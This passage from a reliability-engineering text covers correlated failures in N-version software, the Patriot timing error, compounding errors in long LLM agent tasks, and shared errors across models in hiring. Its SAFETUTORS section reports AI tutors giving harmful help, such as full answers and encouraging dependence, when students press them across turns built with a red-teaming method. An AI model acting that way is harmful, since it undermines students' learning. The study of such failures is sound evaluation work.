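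Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Irvine program failed on 97 of the million tests, and one Virginia program failed on 94 of those 97. The Virginia program failed 323 times in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be about 0.03.

About half of the bugs involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees. Programs with the same bug could still fail on different inputs. The cosine bug made individual versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight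 times.

Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some critics had described their work inaccurately. The original paper had already dealt with several likely objections. Most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience, but the one with the most experience of real-time systems also wrote bugs that other versions shared. The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, but a company would probably duplicate only the small critical parts of a large system.

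Knight and Leveson claimed that N-version programming can be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless, and they limited this result to the problem they had tested. Butler and Finelli report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that other researchers' experiments have since confirmed it. The objections are good reasons not to apply the tenfold excess to other software, but they do little to support the assumption that versions fail independently.

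### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their authors share nothing except the problem. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this with a model in which some inputs are harder than others for whoever writes the program. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a single version. Two separately written versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and the average of this over all inputs is

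p² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than p² suggests, even though their authors worked independently.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version has a 10% chance of failing on any hard input, and that no version fails on the other inputs. A single version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two versions fail together on 1% of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000, the same rate as for the two pumps with β = 0.1. A majority vote of three versions would be wrong about once in 3,600 inputs. This is better than a single version, but if the versions failed independently, the vote would be wrong only about once in 330,000 inputs.

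A majority vote can also increase the failure rate. If each version had a 60% chance of failing on a hard input, the majority would be wrong on about 65% of hard inputs. Eckhardt and Lee therefore derive a condition under which several versions are better than one.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to versions that programmers write by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard with one method may be easy with another. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures how closely an input's difficulty with one method matches its difficulty with the other, and which can be zero or negative. Suppose a second method also has 1% hard inputs, with the same 10% chance of failure on each. If both methods have the same hard inputs, the versions fail together once in 10,000 inputs. If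 the two sets overlap only by chance, the rate is one in a million, the same as if the versions failed independently. If the sets do not overlap, the versions never fail together.

So in theory, deliberately different methods can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. But it is hard to know in advance whether two methods are likely to fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that designers must estimate the dependence afresh for each system, because success in earlier projects is weak evidence about the next one. They conclude from the experiments that diverse versions improve on a single version, but by much less than they would if their failures were independent.

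### What testing cannot establish

When a finished system's failure rate is very low, measuring it takes too long to be a substitute for calculating it. Butler and Finelli consider a computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for life-critical systems. A computer that just meets this requirement would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

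Assuming that software versions fail independently doesn't get around this, because nobody can test whether joint failures are as rare as that assumption predicts. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, a rate testers can measure, independence predicts that a majority vote will fail about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Independence predicts about three joint failures in ten billion hours. If the true rate were one in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of containing no joint failure, and the engineers might believe that the system was over 300 times as safe as it was.

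Littlewood and Strigini use a different argument to show that, as with the rule of three, claims about future use depend on the length of the test. They consider an observer who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is one half. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program an even chance of running for another billion without failing.

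Fixing bugs as they appear has diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent ones first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Across 5,000 installations, each of these bugs would cause an error about once a year.

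Some complex systems are very reliable. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but argue that nobody can know a system is this reliable until it has been used a great deal. A good development method provides some evidence in advance, though not much. Even if a method has succeeded in all ten of its past projects, an observer with no other information would still give the eleventh a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Mathematical proofs can rule out many errors, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

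One alternative is to avoid relying on such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower rate must also have a separate safety system. The beta factor matters again here, because the second system must not share the first one's faults.

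### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Errors can also build up inside a running system until it stops working. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress (GAO), attributes the failure to a timing error in the battery's computer.

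The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it started. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted this count into seconds with only 24 bits of precision, which lost about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth of a second counted. The radar searched for the missile only within a small predicted area, the range gate. As the timing error grew, the range gate moved away from the missile.

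| Hours of running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After the system had been running for about 20 hours, an incoming missile would fall outside the range gate and the system could not track it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The error was systematic, so it grew in proportion to running time. If the error in each tenth of a second had been random but the same size, the total after 100 hours would typically have been about 0.0002 seconds, and the range gate would have moved by less than half a metre. Another battery running the same software for just as long would have provided no protection.

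The error hardly mattered for the Patriot's original purpose. The Patriot's designers expected it to defend against aircraft in Europe, which fly much more slowly than a Scud, and to run for only a few hours at each site. But the Army placed batteries in permanent positions in Saudi Arabia and Israel.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the Patriot's range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long. They released a software correction on 16 February, but they did not calculate when the system would stop working. They could have done so by simple extrapolation from the Israeli data, since the Patriot loses its target at a shift of 50%. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. The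 corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. An order to restart every few hours would have kept the error small without any new software. The battery could then have tracked the Scud, though it might still have failed to hit it.

### What carries over to AI

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) review how these methods apply to AI and find that the basic procedure still works. Engineers define what counts as a failure, state the conditions of use, record failures together with exposure, and check whether repairs lower the failure rate. Some terms need new meanings. Exposure might be miles driven, hours spent on tasks or calls to software tools, and a repair might be retraining a model or restricting what it may do.

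Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they advise against multiplying the reliabilities of separate components unless there is evidence that they fail independently. Shared failures have become a more pressing problem because language models make it easy to write many versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes a new wave of experiments with this approach. Versions written by one model have, in effect, the same author, so their bugs may overlap more than those of Knight and Leveson's students. Even separately trained models may fail on the same inputs.

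Littlewood and Miller's result suggests that a checker should work differently from the system it checks. For an AI that calculates invoices, an ordinary program that adds up the figures may therefore be a better check than a second language model. Pan and colleagues make the related point that an agent in a chain only reprocesses the existing evidence, and may lose part of it, if it receives no new information.

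The review also applies standard methods to self-driving cars, using reports of every time a car left autonomous mode on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 such events, the most of the four companies studied, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles, because it drove by far the most miles. Zoox had 58 events, but its rate was seven times as high as Waymo's.

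The rate at which Waymo's cars left autonomous mode appeared to fall by about 2% a month. However, the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent, and after a correction for this the decline was indistinguishable from chance. Cruise's rate fell by 7% a month, and that decline was still distinguishable from chance after the same correction. These figures don't measure harm, because a car can leave autonomous mode without crashing and can behave dangerously without anyone taking over.

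In another of the review's examples, which concerns compounding, researchers inserted errors into a simulated car's systems for detecting objects and finding its position. A statistical model in which an error in one system raises the error rate in the others fitted the results better than a model with independent errors. Engineers could study agents in the same way if they had detailed records of which error came first and what followed.

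The limits on testing apply less directly to language models. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but can process one quickly in a test. If a system received one input a day and testers could check each in a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing would shrink to 1.3 years. Developers can often save time in a similar way with language models by running millions of test prompts in parallel. But someone must still decide whether each answer is right. Knight and Leveson had a trusted reference program for this, and most tasks for language models have nothing comparable.

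Pan and colleagues stress that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested. When a developer changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it searches, earlier evidence may no longer hold, and the affected parts need new tests. A product that changes every few weeks may never build a long failure-free record in any one configuration.

Agents that keep notes between tasks partly resemble the Patriot case, since a false or outdated note can mislead them long afterwards. Pan and colleagues recommend controls on what such an agent stores, how long it keeps each item and how it resolves contradictions. But the Patriot's error grew at a fixed rate, so one measurement was enough to calculate a safe running time. An agent's memory has no comparable formula, and errors in its notes might grow, shrink or disappear depending on the task.

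The largest gap is in the data, because public reports of AI incidents rarely record how many tasks the same systems completed without trouble. Pan and colleagues therefore use the reports to classify causes, not to calculate failure rates. They call for a public database that links each agent failure to the system's exposure, version, tools and permissions. Until one exists, nobody can estimate failure rates for agents in use the way the review does for cars.

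## Experiments on errors in long agent tasks

In an experiment, unlike in ordinary use, researchers can count an agent's steps and check every result. They can therefore test the chain formula, which assumes that every step has the same independent risk of failure. The formula predicts too much failure on some tasks and too little on others.

### Editing documents and reversing the edits

Long editing jobs are hard to grade because somebody has to work out the correct result of every edit. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) avoid this problem with a test called DELEGATE-52, which pairs each edit with an instruction that reverses it. In one example, a model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original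 document, so any difference in content counts as damage.

The test uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. A run consists of ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and the model works on its own previous output. Each edit takes place in a new session, where the model sees the files but has no memory of earlier edits. For each field, a program breaks the document into its parts and scores how much of the original has survived. Rewriting 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, but changing 200 grams to 800 can lower it sharply.

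All 19 models damaged the documents, losing half the content on average by the end. The best three kept between 71.5% and 80.9%. The models damaged Python code least, and 17 of the 19 scored at least 98% on it after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Much as in the chain formula, if every round trip destroyed the same share of what was left, the score after ten round trips would be the score after one, raised to the tenth power.

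| Model | Score after one round trip | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

All five models did better than the formula predicts, but by very different amounts. Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a short test would not have shown most of the difference between them.

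These scores are not estimates of how much content office workers lose. Few people edit a document 20 times without looking at it, and Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the study as a controlled evaluation of how well models preserve information. Newer models probably do better, too. GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, kept 71.5%.

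### A few large failures behind a smooth average

Averaged over hundreds of runs, the score falls gradually, by a few points per round trip. But in a single run, a model typically returns the document almost intact several times, then loses 10 to 30 points or more in one round trip.

Laban and colleagues call any loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. Such failures caused 81% of the total damage for GPT 5.4, 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97% for the weakest model. About 62% of Gemini's runs had no critical failure. The paper's averages imply that critical failures removed about 50 points per run in the other 38%, while smaller losses averaged about three points per run across all runs. Few documents therefore ended near Gemini's average final score of 80.9%, because most had little damage and a minority lost around half of their content.

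This looks like a rare severe error becoming likely over many uses rather than many trivial errors adding up, but a critical failure doesn't have to come from a large mistake. A round trip contains two complex edits of a document several pages long, so a loss of 10 points could come from one misfiled section or dozens of small slips. One wrong digit can also lower the score by many points if the scoring program weights that number heavily. The test can't distinguish these cases because it compares documents only after both edits.

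Some errors also compounded. In the round trips with the lowest scores, about 8% of the instructions had become impossible to follow, for example because earlier errors had removed the items those instructions referred to.

The timing of critical failures also tests the chain formula. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 13.9% of its runs. If that rate had stayed constant, 78% of runs would have had at least one by the tenth round trip, but only 55% did. Among runs that had not yet had one, the rate averaged about 10% per round trip over the first six round trips and 4% over the last four.

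One possible reason is that difficult documents fail early, so the runs that remain are mostly on easy documents. This is the effect of mixed difficulty that Zhao describes. Another is that most documents had fewer than ten different edits, so later round trips often repeated an edit that the model had already handled.

In a separate experiment with 50 of the documents, GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of the content when it made and reversed the same edit ten times, but only 66.9% when it made and reversed ten different edits. The chain formula assumes that each step has an independent chance of failure, but a model that has successfully reversed an edit once will probably succeed again, so ten repeats carry much less risk than ten new edits.

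Stronger models also do damage that is harder to notice. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models, where the rest was content that was still there but wrong. A user is more likely to notice that a ledger has shrunk by a third than that several amounts have changed.

### Document size, distractors, tools and longer runs

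Larger documents lost more of their content. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word) and 59.9% in documents of 10,000 tokens. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the share kept by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten.

Laban and colleagues say that the effect of size "snowballs" over a run, but their experiment shows the damage from size accumulating without accelerating. Ten round trips that each added 0.7 points of damage would produce a gap of about 7 points, twice the gap they measured.

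The main experiment also gave the models distractors, which were files on related topics that weren't needed for any edit. In all four models tested, distractors lowered scores more after ten round trips than after one. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 points after ten. For GPT 5.1, the gain grew from 3.3 points to 6.5.

The researchers gave four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code, and all four did worse than without them, by six points on average and by three for GPT 5.4. The models mostly rewrote whole files, even though the tools should have let them change a single line. They also had to process two to five times as much text. The software around the models was basic, and a better-designed agent might well do better with tools than without.

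In runs of 100 interactions, content loss continued but slowed. GPT 5.4 lost 27 percentage points in the first 20 interactions and another 14 in the next 80, finishing at 58.7%. The longer runs reused the same edits, so they probably understate the damage that 100 different edits would do.

### Longer tasks or harder tasks

Success rates also fall as tasks get longer when the agent has to produce a result, not just preserve a document. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report one of the largest such experiments. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, three times in each of two set-ups, for 23,392 runs in all. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. With the standard set-up, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% up to half an hour, 50.5% up to two hours and 52.1% on longer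 tasks.

The researchers argue that success falls faster than the chain formula predicts because an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. In their example, they treat the third group of tasks as four times as long as the first. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of tasks in the first group, so the formula predicts 33% for the third, but the model achieved 22%. However, when the same calculation is applied to all ten models, eight did better than predicted. The average success rate on the third group was 50.5%, compared with a predicted 46%. The data therefore do not show that success generally falls faster than the formula predicts.

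The decline also depended heavily on the kind of work. On a measure that gives partial credit for finished subtasks, coding scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to fail. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a coding task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

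The longer coding tasks also differed in kind from the shorter ones. A short task might be to fix a bug in a single function, while a very long one might be to convert a whole program to a newer version of its language. Agents would probably succeed less often at the conversion even if errors did not accumulate. Limits on the number of steps and the amount of text per run may have lowered the scores on long tasks further.

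Failures near the start of a task support this explanation. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the figure rose from 2% to 11%. Many of the long tasks were probably harder from the beginning. Khanal and colleagues ordered the subtasks from easiest to hardest, so an agent that fails before finishing the first one has had little time to accumulate errors. They interpret the increase differently, as evidence that errors are correlated between steps.

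The same problem affects Ord's half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard rate. Ord fitted it to data from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. It found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024. But METR's long tasks are not just short tasks joined together, so a constant hazard rate may fit the decline in success on longer tasks well even if much of that decline comes from the tasks being harder. Chen and colleagues add that researchers still dispute whether human time on benchmark tasks carries over to messier real work.

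### The same step, repeated

An experiment needs long tasks made of the same steps as short ones to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* comes close to this, testing nine models on four artificial tasks, such as updating account balances or applying a series of small edits to a string of letters. Success still fell as the number of steps grew, so difficulty cannot explain the whole decline.

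In the task most like ordinary agent work, the model had to follow a chain of hidden links, using a tool to inspect each location before it could find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% with sixteen. The chain formula predicts about 76% for sixteen links, the square of the rate for eight. DeepSeek-V3 also fell below the formula, with 67% at eight links and 27% at sixteen, where the formula predicts 45%. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each may rest on only 15 runs, but Qwen's fall from 87% to 13% is too large to be chance. The hazard rate seems to rise with length on this task, unlike in DELEGATE-52.

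The models were small or old, and current ones could probably follow much longer chains. The warning still applies to testers, because Qwen2.5-72B's perfect scores at two and four links did not predict its performance at sixteen.

The study's best-known finding is that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. The paper describes this as a rising hazard rate, but a hazard rate is measured only over runs that have not yet failed, and these accuracy figures include runs that had. If a model gets one account balance wrong, its later balances will be wrong too, even if it does every later sum correctly. The first error typically came about a third of the way through a run, and models rarely recovered from it. Errors carried forward could therefore explain the whole fall in accuracy, even if the chance of a new error did not increase.

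Another experiment in the study tested whether agents fail because the task has many steps or because the text they must read grows longer, two causes that Chen and colleagues warn researchers often confuse. One version of the tasks kept the number of steps the same but cut the history the model could see. Success then fell more steeply with task length. Another version gave all the instructions in one message, and success fell about as steeply as in the original. Deleting old messages is a common way to save money on long tasks, but this evidence suggests it can make errors more likely, presumably because the model loses results it still needs.

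Some runs collapse instead of slowly getting worse. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business for months of simulated time. Each decision was simple, such as ordering stock or setting a price. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed badly. An agent might misread a delivery date or forget an order, then spend the rest of the run on irrelevant messages. The collapses did not coincide with the model's context window filling up. As in DELEGATE-52, the average result across runs does not represent either the good runs or the failed ones.

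Khanal and colleagues looked for similar collapses by measuring when an agent's choice of tools suddenly became disorderly. These collapses occurred in up to 19% of runs, most often in the strongest models, which tried more ambitious plans. On long tasks, letting agents keep notes as they worked either lowered the partial-credit score or left it unchanged for each of the ten models.

### Harm that grows during a conversation

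These experiments measure failed tasks and damaged files. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry, measures something closer to harm. Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A good tutor suggests putting 2 into the equation to check. A harmful one gives the answer, 5, with the full working. One such reply hardly matters, but a student who is always given the answer may never learn to solve equations alone.

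The test covers 11 types of harm, including encouraging students to skip the thinking, discouraging them from checking their own work, and teaching false information. Eleven models answered 3,135 single questions and took part in 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns. Three other models judged the answers by majority vote. The average harm rate was 6 to 11 percentage points higher in conversations than on single questions, depending on the subject.

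The paper highlights a much larger increase, from 17.7% to 77.8%, but this is for only one of the 11 types, which covers students trusting the tutor too much, depending on it or becoming emotionally attached to it. This would naturally appear more often in a conversation than in a single answer. False or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%, perhaps because the earlier turns gave the models more context.

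The comparison does not isolate the effect of length. Hazra and colleagues wrote the conversations so that the student pushes harder for harmful help with each turn, using a method from security testing. The single questions also differed from those in the conversations. A cleaner test would ask the same final question with and without the earlier turns. The results show that a tutor's score on single questions can be a poor guide to its behaviour with a persistent student, but not how much of the difference comes from earlier errors. The judges also rated only the tutor's replies and did not assess what any student learned.

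### A million steps without an error

Long tasks can succeed if something corrects the errors along the way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move would spoil it.

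MAKER handles each move as a separate task. A fresh copy of a language model receives the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Several copies do this for the same move, and the system accepts an answer once it has at least k more votes than any other.

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. Any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with every right and wrong vote swapped, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original series contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so the mirror image is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. This is true of every such series, so the chance that the system accepts the right answer is

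1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For s moves with independent errors, the chance of a perfect run is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s).

If each vote is 99% accurate, (1 − p)/p is 1/99. When the system requires a three-vote lead, it accepts a wrong move about once in 970,000 decisions. Over the whole puzzle, it would make about 1.1 wrong moves on average and have a 34% chance of a perfect run. Requiring a four-vote lead lowers the error rate to about one in 96 million decisions and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99%.

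The larger lead takes about 4.1 votes per move instead of 3.1, which is only a third more. Each vote added to the lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so a lead of five would be enough for a task a hundred times as long.

For the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, and required a lead of three votes. That lead was enough because the model's shorter answers were wrong only about once in 1,000. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

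### What voting requires

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true in the experiment. When the model answered 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times. During the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

The researchers reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Length was a warning sign because roughly one in ten answers above about 700 tokens was wrong. Correcting the format of badly formatted answers let through more shared errors than discarding them.

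More votes help only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the right answer to a particular move 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of four selects it 16% of the time. A single such move among the million would spoil most runs, however accurate the model was on the others. Votes from different models could help, but only if the models do not share the error.

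The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Each position has one right move under the given strategy, so a simple program can count matching answers. The position fits in a few lines of text, and no agent needs to know the earlier moves. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether models could follow a plan, not devise one. The paper acknowledges that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle without AI.

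The steps also need to be small. If each agent had to return 100 moves at once, far fewer answers would be entirely correct. At 99% accuracy per move, the paper's cost formula implies that the whole task would cost about 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per agent as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

Most office work is harder to divide into small, separate steps. Two correct summaries of a report will use different words, so a program cannot simply count matching answers. Many errors also concern the document as a whole. In DELEGATE-52, edits that split, merged or reclassified content went worse than local changes to the text. *DocOps* (2026), another test of document editing, found that agents often made edits that looked sensible on their own but left pages in the wrong order or destroyed a spreadsheet's formulas. A vote on each small edit would not catch an error visible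 only in the whole file.

Dividing up the work can make errors harder to correct. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared single agents that search the web with systems in which one agent assigns the searching to others. On questions where a website refused access to a page, the single agents answered about 73% correctly, while the divided systems answered 52% to 54% correctly. A single agent sees the refusal and can look elsewhere. In the divided systems, the agent that writes the answer receives only the searcher's final report, which may not mention the refusal. The divided systems also met more refusals, so they may have faced harder questions or chosen worse sources.

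Notes passed between agents can also carry old errors forward. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) gave agents an earlier agent's notes, some of them outdated, along with enough current evidence to solve the task. Stronger models relied less on the outdated notes, apparently because they compared them with newer ones. When there was nothing to compare them with, outdated notes made every model perform worse. Giving models more time to reason did not remove the problem. The most reliable remedy was to select which notes to pass on.

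Checks between steps work best when they do not depend on another model's general impression. Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to rate how well edited documents matched the originals. When the two were of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores from the field-specific programs. Documents with serious errors often got high ratings because they looked much like the originals. For a ledger, a program could count the entries and recalculate the totals after each edit. This could catch many of the large failures in the round trip where they happen, before later edits build on the damaged ledger.

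## Experiments on errors that different models share

The million-step puzzle run succeeded because separate answers for the same move rarely contained the same mistake. Organisations that all rely on one model lose this protection, and those that use different models may have less of it than they expect. Researchers refer to the widespread use of one algorithm as "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop and can lose it to a single disease.

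### When a better tool makes the total worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even under normal conditions, whereas the analogy suggests that it matters only when something unusual goes wrong. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter or a tool that is more accurate than the recruiters but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available.

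Suppose one of several applicants is a star and the rest are equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks the star first 70% of the time, the tool does so 90% of the time, and each ranks the star last the rest of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the star.

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 45.5% | 38.5% |
| Firm uses the tool | 58.5% | 45% |

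Each firm does better with the tool, whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, neither hires the star when the tool misses, which happens 10% of the time. If they use two recruiters instead, the star goes unhired only when both recruiters miss, which happens 9% of the time. The loss here is one percentage point, but it is larger with a tool that is right 83% of the time. Each firm still does better by using that tool, but the star goes unhired 17% of the time.

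Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this result. If two conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate tool that both firms would choose and that leaves both worse off. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second is that the firm that chooses second does better on average when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

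This shows that a loss can occur, but not how large it can be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg) proves an upper limit on the loss for any number of firms. Roughly, if every source of advice is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one, then once no firm wants to change its source, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best possible total.

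The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best arrangement. If firms that choose early have already taken at least half the value of the best arrangement's hires, the firms' total includes that value. Otherwise, more than half is still available, and firms could get it by switching to the sources they would use in the best arrangement. No firm would gain by switching, so the firms' current total must be at least as large as the value still available.

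Kleinberg and colleagues find this reassuring, but a guarantee of half still allows a large loss, and no such guarantee exists if the advice can be arbitrarily biased towards weaker applicants. The total also measures only what firms gain, not what happens to an applicant whom every firm rejects.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Buying from different companies avoids the problem only if their models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using three datasets. Two contained models' answers to multiple-choice questions from public leaderboards. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

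Two accurate models often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions both models got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Almost every pair of models exceeded the chance rate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

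Models from the same company shared more errors, by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on Helm. A shared base architecture added about eight points on Hugging Face. On Helm, raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added more than five points, over twice the effect of a shared company. A buyer who picks the best model from each of several companies therefore gets less independence than one would expect from the number of companies. The models date from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern has continued, current models make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those errors are shared.

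### Shared errors in hiring

Kim and colleagues also used the CVs to simulate job markets. In one simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. These figures measure how concentrated the rejections were, not how many were mistakes, since some applicants may have been unsuitable.

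In another simulation, 30 firms each had one place, and 60 applicants could choose among their offers. The firms filled all 30 places whatever models they used, so sharing a model changed who was hired and where, but not how many people were hired. On average, counting only those who were hired, applicants ended up at firms they liked better when all the firms shared one model, because those the model rated highly received many offers.

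Firms were least likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest when they all used the same model. They were most likely to do so when each used a recent model from a different company. The errors of those recent models were more alike than those of a random mix of old and new models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

Sending more applications also helped less when firms shared a model. An applicant who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as one who sent a single application if firms' preferences were random, but only about twice as likely if all the firms used the same model. Someone whom the shared model wrongly ranks low gains little by applying elsewhere, so the same people are harmed repeatedly.

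### Ten copies of one forecaster

Copies of one model share even more errors than different models do. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. The market price serves as the group's forecast.

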